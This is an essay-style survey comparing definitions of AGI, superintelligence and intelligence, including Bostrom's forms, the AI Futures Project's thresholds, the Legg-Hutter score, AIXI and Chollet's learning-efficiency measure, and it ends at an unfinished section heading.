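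### Whether to drop the term

Toner thinks AGI has become a harmful term. She compares it to a cloud of related ideas, which is useful for pointing in a general direction from far away but useless from inside it. Today, by AGI, one speaker may mean o3 with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine with a conscious, humanlike mind. She would prefer that people name the milestone that matters to their argument, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

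Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI is not a milestone. The atomic bomb was one because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. They also find a flaw in every way of defining it. Definitions based on impact describe the state of the world, so they call testing them in a laboratory "a category error". For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to optimise for the benchmarks. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

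Much of this argument relies on Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, gives evidence on both sides. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and sufficiently capable systems might help to speed up their own deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that AI which improves itself could cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of such AI. Their case against treating AGI as the decisive threshold is therefore stronger than any case against thresholds in general.

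Others object to AGI as a goal for research. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the competing definitions reflect incompatible values. If they are right, agreeing on a wording would not end the dispute.

The usual defence of the term is that a vague word can still indicate a direction. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on LessWrong, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. The travellers all know which way to go when they are far away, but as they approach they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway. The post suggests that the current disagreement over AGI is likewise a sign that it is close. This is weak evidence, because researchers were already disagreeing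 when machines were far less capable. According to Aguilera Briones, a survey about two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The comparison also supports Toner's point, since "New York" doesn't tell someone in Times Square which way to go, and the post itself calls for more precise definitions.

However, more specific terms do not always stay specific. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition either, and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties when they use it. It seems reasonable to keep "AGI" for loose talk about where the field is heading, and to avoid it wherever a date, a payment or a legal duty depends on its meaning.

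### Which definition suits which purpose

The definitions based on mental abilities and on learning are the most useful for scientific work because they show what a system lacks. Scientists can report a system's whole profile without judging whether it is AGI. The Levels work well as a short description of a system, as long as the description includes the list of tasks and the share of them required.

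Forecasters need an event that people can recognise when it happens, and small changes in wording can move their dates a long way. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat this gap as an effect of framing. A definition based on economic value suits forecasting best if it fixes the list of jobs. For example, Aguilera Briones describes a threshold of AI that could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. A forecast should also specify whether it concerns the first such system in a laboratory, its wide use or its effects on society, because a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

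In policy, the choice of definition depends on the harm or benefit at stake. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before they meet any definition of AGI, so safety rules should refer to those capabilities directly. Employment policy can follow economic measures, which usually allow more time to respond. Leaving the term undefined causes problems in policy too. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

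Contracts need the most precise definitions, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows what can go wrong. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI would reportedly make the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration, while some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last until AGI. In April 2026, without explaining why, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. For most contracts, a calendar date would be safer than any definition of AGI. If the parties need a capability test, the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is the closest to usable, but the contract would still have to name the exact test items, the permitted harness and an independent examiner.

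## How superintelligence is defined

Like a definition of AGI, a definition of superintelligence has to specify which tasks count and which humans the system is compared with. It also has to specify how far above those humans the system must perform. Early definitions described this margin with words such as "far" and "greatly", while recent ones include attempts to measure it.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

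*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good concluded that such a machine could design even better ones. If those machines did the same, they would cause what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could also start this process, even though it would not meet his definition.

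Good compared the machine with individual people, so a machine could far surpass every one of them and still achieve less than a company or a scientific field. The word "all" also makes his definition very strict, since a machine would not qualify if any person could keep up with it in even one intellectual activity.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions that the "all" in the earlier definition did not, but "greatly" is no more exact than the earlier "far". Bostrom also did not say whether the comparison was with individual humans or with organisations.

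Bostrom also distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to this chapter of the book, compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

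A single fast mind can do almost anything that a comparable group can, although a group may have more varied knowledge. A group needs work that it can divide, and its members spend time communicating. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, for example if a fast mind used its extra time to design a better one.

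### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have their main advantages because an AI is a program whose full code is available. Any computer that is powerful enough can run it, and its operators can pause it, back it up, speed it up or move it to better hardware.

They can also copy it, including everything it has learned. Training one radiologist takes many years, whereas a company that trained an equally good AI could run thousands of copies as soon as it had enough chips, and shut them down when demand fell.

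Copies of an AI can share experience more directly than people can. A person has to put what they have learned into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. An AI's inputs and outputs are already digital, so other systems can store them, replay them and train on them. Copies with the same design can also average the changes that training makes to their weights, so each learns from what all of them encountered. But an agent cannot always learn to make decisions by replaying another agent's record, because what followed an action may differ from what the action caused.

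Electronic components can also be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, according to Bostrom's figures as reported in *Superintelligence 5*. These figures do not show that a digital mind would think millions of times faster, because they compare only components, and a program may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion.

Brains also have some advantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, argues that people develop deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on information only slowly, and that a machine without this limit may never need them. Models learn many human abstractions from human writing, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is enough. They are more confident that the advantages of digital systems will grow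 as computers improve.

### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress, distinguishes two milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed the best human at these tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

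Chess ratings show how large this margin is. Suppose that the median professional has a rating of 2500 and the best human 2850. These figures are only illustrative. The gap is 350 points, and twice that is 700, so the bar for superintelligence at chess is 2850 + 700 = 3550. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 700-point lead gives an expected score of about 98%. The best human, with a 350-point lead, would score about 88% against the median professional.

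"Twice the gap" makes sense only on a scale with equal intervals, where a difference of a given size represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Elo ratings are built this way, since a 100-point lead always gives an expected score of 64%. Many other measures lack equal intervals, and the definition can then set an impossible bar. If the median professional scores 70% on an exam and the best scores 95%, the bar would be 145%. If the median translator needs 60 minutes for a document and the best needs 20, the bar would be minus 60 minutes. Using ratios gives a sensible standard for the translators, but only by changing the scale. The best translator is three times as fast as the median, so a superintelligence would have to be nine times as fast as the best and finish in just over two minutes.

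The AI Futures Project therefore measures the gap in standard deviations, a common unit for how far a result lies from the average. It imagines drawing unlimited people from the process that produced the real population, as if from parallel Earths, and estimates what share the AI would beat. A standard formula for the bell curve converts this percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median. The median is zero on this scale, so an ASI's score must be three times the best human's.

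This gives every task the same scale, but no one could observe a result that far above the median. If the best human is one in a million, they are about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and the threshold is about 14.3 standard deviations above it. Fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach it. Even if everyone trained for the task, it would take more than 10^35 Earths with today's population to expect one such person. Anyone applying the definition has to extrapolate from the people who exist, and the answer depends on how they extrapolate.

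The project defines its "median professional" as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if all of them had trained professionally for the task. It doesn't use actual professionals because some professions are much more selective than others. In chess, this median would probably be well below 2500. If it were 2000, the gap would grow to 850 points and the bar would rise to 4550. The definition thus has the odd result that a machine has to be better when the typical professional is weaker.

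For its forecasts, the project uses a more concrete test of TED-AI. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The test for ASI covers the same 95% of jobs and adds the required margin over the best human. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later forecast from the same project, describes TED-AI as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. A system that only equalled the top experts would meet the 2025 wording but not this one.

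### A research field working for ten years

Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with groups of people. One reason is that a single AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it hard to say what an individual AI is. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must do this in virtually all areas of human activity.

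Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years, and 50,000 experts put in 500,000 over the same period. The lower figure equals the entire careers of 2,500 people who each work for 40 years. The threshold does not specify how long the system may take, but a system that finished in one year would have to produce at least as much as 100,000 experts working for that year.

A threshold stated in expert-years is less exact than it sounds, because people working on one problem get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy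 discoveries, and doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down. On either explanation, a standard of 500,000 expert-years is much less than five times as demanding as one of 100,000.

A large group does not help with some tasks. For example, a committee of 10,000 chess players would probably play worse than its strongest member. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a group's performance as the best it could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size.

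No one can run this comparison directly. A rough substitute is a case where a system solves a problem that a whole field had worked on for decades, but few single problems have occupied tens of thousands of experts.

### When people can add nothing

Another possible definition sets the threshold at human obsolescence, the point at which human help no longer improves a system's performance. Let P(A) be how well the system does a task alone, and P(A + H) the best it could do with human help. The system could always ignore the help, so P(A + H) is never lower than P(A). The definition requires the two to be equal on virtually all tasks.

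This avoids choosing a date for human technology, since the people can bring any tools they like. But it measures whether people can correct the system's mistakes, not how far behind they are. If an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors manage 88%, the doctors are only two points behind, but they add nothing if they also misdiagnose all the patients the AI gets wrong. Doctors who are right 60% of the time still add something to an AI that is right 99% of the time if they can recognise and correct even a few of its mistakes.

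The definition also needs an exception for information that only people have. For example, a patient knows where it hurts, so any system would do better by asking. Without the exception, even a system far beyond human ability would not count as superintelligent, because it would benefit from such questions.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, requires a system to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal means that doing better is impossible. The optimal case covers tasks such as noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. No machine could exceed the best human at that game by twice the gap, as the AI Futures Project's definition requires, so the game has to be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

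Arbital derives a test from this definition. No human or group of humans should be able to predictably correct the system's estimates. A superintelligence might be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but nobody should be able to tell beforehand that its estimate is 10% too low. Similarly, share prices often turn out to be wrong, but someone without private information cannot reliably predict that Microsoft's will rise 20% in the next six months.

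One could run such a test by asking the system for a thousand estimates and having a panel of experts revise each one before the true values are known. The system would fail if the revisions reduced the average error by more than chance would explain. A single good correction would prove little, because with enough revisions some will be improvements by luck.

A similar test applies to plans. If a person can think of a plan that would achieve more of the system's goals than its current plan does, the system is probably not superintelligent. This test is harder to apply because plans have to be judged by the system's own goals, and a choice that looks foolish may serve a goal that observers don't know about.

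Arbital's tests and the obsolescence definition overlap. A system fails both if experts can predictably improve its estimates, because adding those experts would make the system perform better. But a system with perfect judgement could still benefit from extra labour, such as people to interview witnesses while it is busy elsewhere. It would pass Arbital's tests but fail the obsolescence definition, at least until it had enough copies to do all the work itself.

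### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to one real system and three imaginary ones. The million copies are digital versions of a median worker and run at normal speed. The last system matches the best expert in every field but surpasses none.

| Definition | AlphaGo | A million copies of a median worker | One average mind, 1,000 times faster | Expert level in every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
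| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | No | Doubtful | No, if each activity counts separately |
| Bostrom's definition | No | Only if they far outperform existing organisations | Yes, as the speed form | Doubtful |
| Twice the gap | No | No | Probably not | No, but it is TED-AI |
| More than a research field in ten years | No | No, they lack expertise | No, too little work | Not as one copy |
| Humans add nothing | At most in Go | No | No | Doubtful |
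| Superhuman or optimal everywhere | No | No | No | No |

AlphaGo is the easy case, because every definition requires generality.

In one year, the million copies put in a million worker-years, ten times the DeepMind threshold's lower figure of 100,000 expert-years, but their work is not expert work. A million people who cannot follow a proof in advanced mathematics will not produce one by voting. The copies also struggle to meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, since the largest companies already employ more than a million people. Copies of one person might even do worse than a human workforce of the same size. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialising, and they consider it an open question how far near-identical AIs can benefit from diversity.

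The fast mind, by contrast, would learn quickly enough but do too little work. It would live through a forty-year career in about 15 days, so it could learn several professions within months, as far as an average mind can learn them. But in one year it would do only 1,000 years of work, or about 4,400 human working years of about 2,000 hours each if it never rested. That is less than a twentieth of 100,000, and even in the full ten years it would do less than half.

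Bostrom's speed form nevertheless includes this mind. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes that form as doing what a "typical human mind" can do, but much faster. By contrast, *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Whether the fast mind satisfies Good's definition depends on whether an average person with centuries to think could far surpass a genius with a few years. This seems likely for routine analysis, but I would not expect time alone to be enough for a discovery like general relativity.

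The case for calling human-level systems collectively superintelligent is much stronger when they are both numerous and fast. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this collection would not be superintelligence, even though no single system in it is above human level.

Expert-level performance in every field is the most important of the four cases, because the definitions differ most there and AI developers could reach it first. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls general-purpose AI at this level "expert-competitive" and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it. Good's wording supports either view, because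 the system only equals the best person in each separate activity but surpasses everyone who has ever lived when its abilities are taken together. Nobody has been a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and number theorist at once. The system could also notice connections between fields that no individual expert knows well enough to see.

Copying matters more here than it did for the median worker. A million copies of this system would do a million expert-years of work in a year, ten times the lower figure for the DeepMind threshold. If the copies coordinated well, a company could go from expert level to superintelligence by that standard just by buying more chips. This might not be enough to meet the AI Futures Project's standard, which requires work of a higher quality than the best human's, because more copies of the best expert may only produce more work of the same quality. People using different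 standards could therefore disagree by years about when superintelligence arrived, even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

### The limits on any superintelligence

None of these definitions implies that a superintelligence would know everything or be able to do everything. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligent system.

Some limits are physical. No signal travels faster than light, so a message to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one, that would feel like more than a minute, and growing a bacterial culture for 12 hours would feel like 500 days. AI researchers who think very fast would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

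Other limits are computational. A delivery driver who has to visit 60 towns and return to the first can choose between about 7 × 10^79 routes, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Some methods avoid checking most of them, but for some kinds of problem, every known method of finding the exact best answer becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. These limits usually concern the worst case, and approximate methods often work well in practice. Logical limits are stricter, because more computing power can't overcome them. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

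The amount of information available also limits what anyone can learn. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, its true rate of heads could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. A superintelligence could not narrow that range by thinking harder about the same tosses. It would have to toss the coin again or find other evidence, such as the coin's shape. The theory behind the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, sets a maximum on how efficiently any system can learn from data, averaged over all computable environments.

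These limits may be far above anything humans can do. Arbital compares them to the heat of a supernova, which is not infinite but would still destroy anyone who walked into it in a fireproof suit. Genewein and colleagues warn that the limits are a poor guide to which particular achievements are possible. Nobody has shown that curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain would break any of them, so they are no basis for deciding whether a superintelligence could do either.

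## Definitions of intelligence that do not refer to humans

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare a machine with people, so they depend on which people one chooses. They also work poorly for machines that are very unlike people. An IQ score, for example, gives a person's position within a population, which means little for machines whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude. Some researchers have therefore looked for a definition of intelligence that works equally well for a person, a dog and a program.

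### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the features that experts' definitions have in common and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent. It can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person pressing keys.
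- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
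- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

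The weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist collects the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist collects 0.7 in each.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.7 |
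| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.110 |

The specialist scores higher despite being useless in two of the three environments, because the simplest one has about 80% of the weight. The generalist would need to average almost 0.8 to match the specialist's score.

However, only specialists in very simple environments benefit. An agent that mastered the 10-bit environment and nothing else would score about 0.001. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Such a learner would play terrible chess but would gain some extra reward in almost any environment with a simple pattern.

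### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones, using the same weights as the score. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted something else become less probable. It then calculates the average future reward from each available action across the hypotheses, assuming it continues to choose well, and takes the action with the highest average.

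No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the score itself, which is a weighted average of reward across environments. A specialist can still earn more reward at its own task. AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore, because it explores when it expects the information to bring enough reward later and stops when it does not.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment. It is an upper limit, and Genewein and colleagues use the score informally to place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum below it. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is the method that developers use to train a language model. To compare AIXI with a finished model, a researcher would first have to give AIXI all of the model's training data.

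### Objections to the score

The most obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all.

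Legg and Hutter also suggest how to approximate the score. A tester could generate programs at random, use each one as an environment, and give shorter programs more weight. A complexity measure that includes a program's running time would make the calculation possible. The C-Test, an earlier test that researchers have given to people, uses such a measure for letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (continued with m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (continued with g) has a complexity of 12. But a person taking the C-Test only predicts sequences and never has to act. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the full definition is "not straightforward".

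The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple. But a difference of only seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. In the example above, if a different machine needs 10 bits for the first environment and 3 for the last, the specialist's score falls from 0.125 to 0.001, while the generalist's stays at 0.110.

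Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this effect has no limit. Some reference machine gives almost all the weight to a world where the first move AIXI would make brings zero reward forever and any other first move brings the maximum. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. On another machine, acting even once reduces an agent's reward in the world with the most weight, so an agent that always does nothing comes close to the best achievable score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

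One can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe one attempt to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because the equations had no solution. Requiring a short translation program to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. I would still trust the score to rank a capable learner above an agent that acts at random, at least on any machine that someone might choose for ordinary reasons, but not to decide a close contest between a person and a current model.

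Another objection is that most computable worlds do not matter to anyone. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would be far safer, even though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues answer that one could restrict the score to tasks of present or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would remove many of AIXI's guarantees. Either change would also bring humans back into the definition, since someone would have to decide which tasks interest humans.

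Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the goal is not feasible. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method outperforms any other when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter had already replied that their average does not weight problems equally. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy cannot spread it over infinitely many tasks. But an agent does not have to, because it can concentrate on the simple environments that carry most of the weight. Leike and Hutter show that a finite table of memorised moves could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, though the table would be so large that feasibility remains a concern in practice.

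### Chollet's definition: efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to treating skill as intelligence. Developers can make a program skilled at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it would play very well, but it would be unable to play any other game. We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we cannot infer the same about a machine.

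Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches, and value is how much the tester cares about the system reaching it. The other three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

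- Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning and has not yet absorbed. If a fast learner has understood everything after ten lessons, the next 90 add nothing to its experience. A slow learner that needs all 100 has all 100 counted against it.
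- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest perfect response to the practice examples provides.

Practice may not be enough to prepare a learner for new situations, because they can require information that seemed unnecessary during practice. In an example from Chollet, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, which is at −0.1 and labeled "true". A longer program that remembers both original points and copies the label of the nearest one labels this point correctly.

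Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 20% of the solution. The first needs experience worth another 30%, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience worth 80%, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on Chollet's measure, although a test of final skill would show no difference between them. A system that could already do the task would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

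Like the Legg-Hutter score, Chollet's full formula cannot be calculated exactly, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program. In practice he recommends comparing two systems only if they can learn the same tasks, reach the same fixed level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience. His ARC-AGI puzzles follow this approach by assuming only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

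The formula does not mention humans, but Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary" because someone has to choose the tasks and their values, and the only tasks we can sensibly assess are those that matter to people. He compares the human mind to a fit human body, which can run, swim and climb mountains but cannot survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible computer methods. Chollet infers that human intelligence is broad but far from universal, and he rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted.

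*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Aguilera Briones warns that tests built on the definition may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. This is more a problem with the tests than with the definition, which covers any range of tasks one chooses.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

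Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, build on Chollet's idea but want to drop the word "general". They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal for AI research. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against general intelligence with people. Besides pointing out that even Magnus Carlsen is weak at chess by a computer's standards, they reject two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things. They reply that the same adult cannot play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything they choose. They reply that people adapt well only to the kinds of task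 that evolution prepared them for, and cannot learn to echolocate as some animals do. Walking feels easier than chess to us because our ancestors needed to walk, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers.

They also argue that specialists will outperform generalists that have the same resources. Training a model on several unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They conclude that people should use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. But they make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts internally, and they count models that use a suitable subset of their weights for each query as specialised. Even a single model that excelled at both tasks would therefore not refute them. The argument supports specialisation somewhere in the system, but it does not show whether people should build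 one general product or many narrow ones.

SAI is less independent of humans than its supporters suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against human intelligence, but their definition requires a system to exceed humans at every human task. Which other tasks count depends on their "utility", a term the researchers acknowledge they have not defined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria but leave the choice to others.

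"Speed" is ambiguous too. Suppose a person reaches club standard at a new board game after 200 games over 60 days, and a machine does so after two million games in one day. The machine is 60 times faster in days, but the person needed only one ten-thousandth as many games. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly write about time, which favours the machine. Chollet's formula counts information, which would probably favour the person. He accepts that time, computing power, energy or risk may matter more for some purposes. For instance, risk matters little when a machine practises a board game, but it matters a lot when a machine learns to drive, because it could crash.

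### A model and a person on one scale

All three definitions could in principle rank a real model and a real person on the same scale, but each leaves open choices that someone would have to make first.

To compare a person and an AI system on the Legg-Hutter score, a tester could have both play the same few thousand randomly generated games. Legg and Hutter thought that a person would do well in the simplest environments but could not predict the result in complex ones. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore people, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The ranking would depend on the choice of reference machine, and it would be weak evidence of which was better at a job such as practising law.

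Chollet's approach is more practical for tasks that are new to both the model and the person. Reading that is irrelevant to the task does not count against the model, but it is hard to establish how much of its enormous reading is relevant. It is also unclear whether to test the model or its training method. Chollet regards a trained network as the product of an intelligent process, so in his view the intelligence belongs to the training method. Yet today's models can work out an unfamiliar game during a single session without any change to their weights, which looks like learning by the model itself. For SAI, the tester would have to fix the tasks, the target level and the unit of speed, and could then time both the model and the person.

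The definitions differ more over a system that knows a great deal but learns slowly. Legg and Hutter's definition counts an agent's rewards regardless of how it gets them, so a table of memorised answers would score highly if it covered enough environments. Knowledge of the real world would help much less, because it applies to few of the simple environments that carry the most weight. Where it doesn't apply, a slow learner would miss much of the reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and each possible reward is half the one before. An agent that misses the first five loses 97% of the total.

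By Chollet's definition, this system is skilled but not very intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) supports that view by observing that teachers tend to consider fast learners, rather than "walking encyclopedias", gifted. Under SAI, the system's rating depends on whether tasks it already knows count. It looks excellent if they do, because it needs no time to adapt to them, but poor if only new skills count.

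*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats useful knowledge and the efficiency of acquiring more as separate quantities. On this view, a deployed system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero but still has some intelligence. Using two quantities seems to describe a system better than any single number. A hospital that needs reliable diagnoses of known diseases should care mostly about the system's existing knowledge, while one facing a new disease should also ask how many cases the system needs before it can recognise the disease.

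## Breadth: what tests of knowledge and cognitive abilities show

To measure how general a system is, testers usually choose a list of human abilities, test the system on each one and compare its results with people's. Another method is a single exam that covers many academic subjects. Systems have improved greatly on the hardest exam of this kind, but that exam leaves out most of the abilities on the lists.

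### The AGI score

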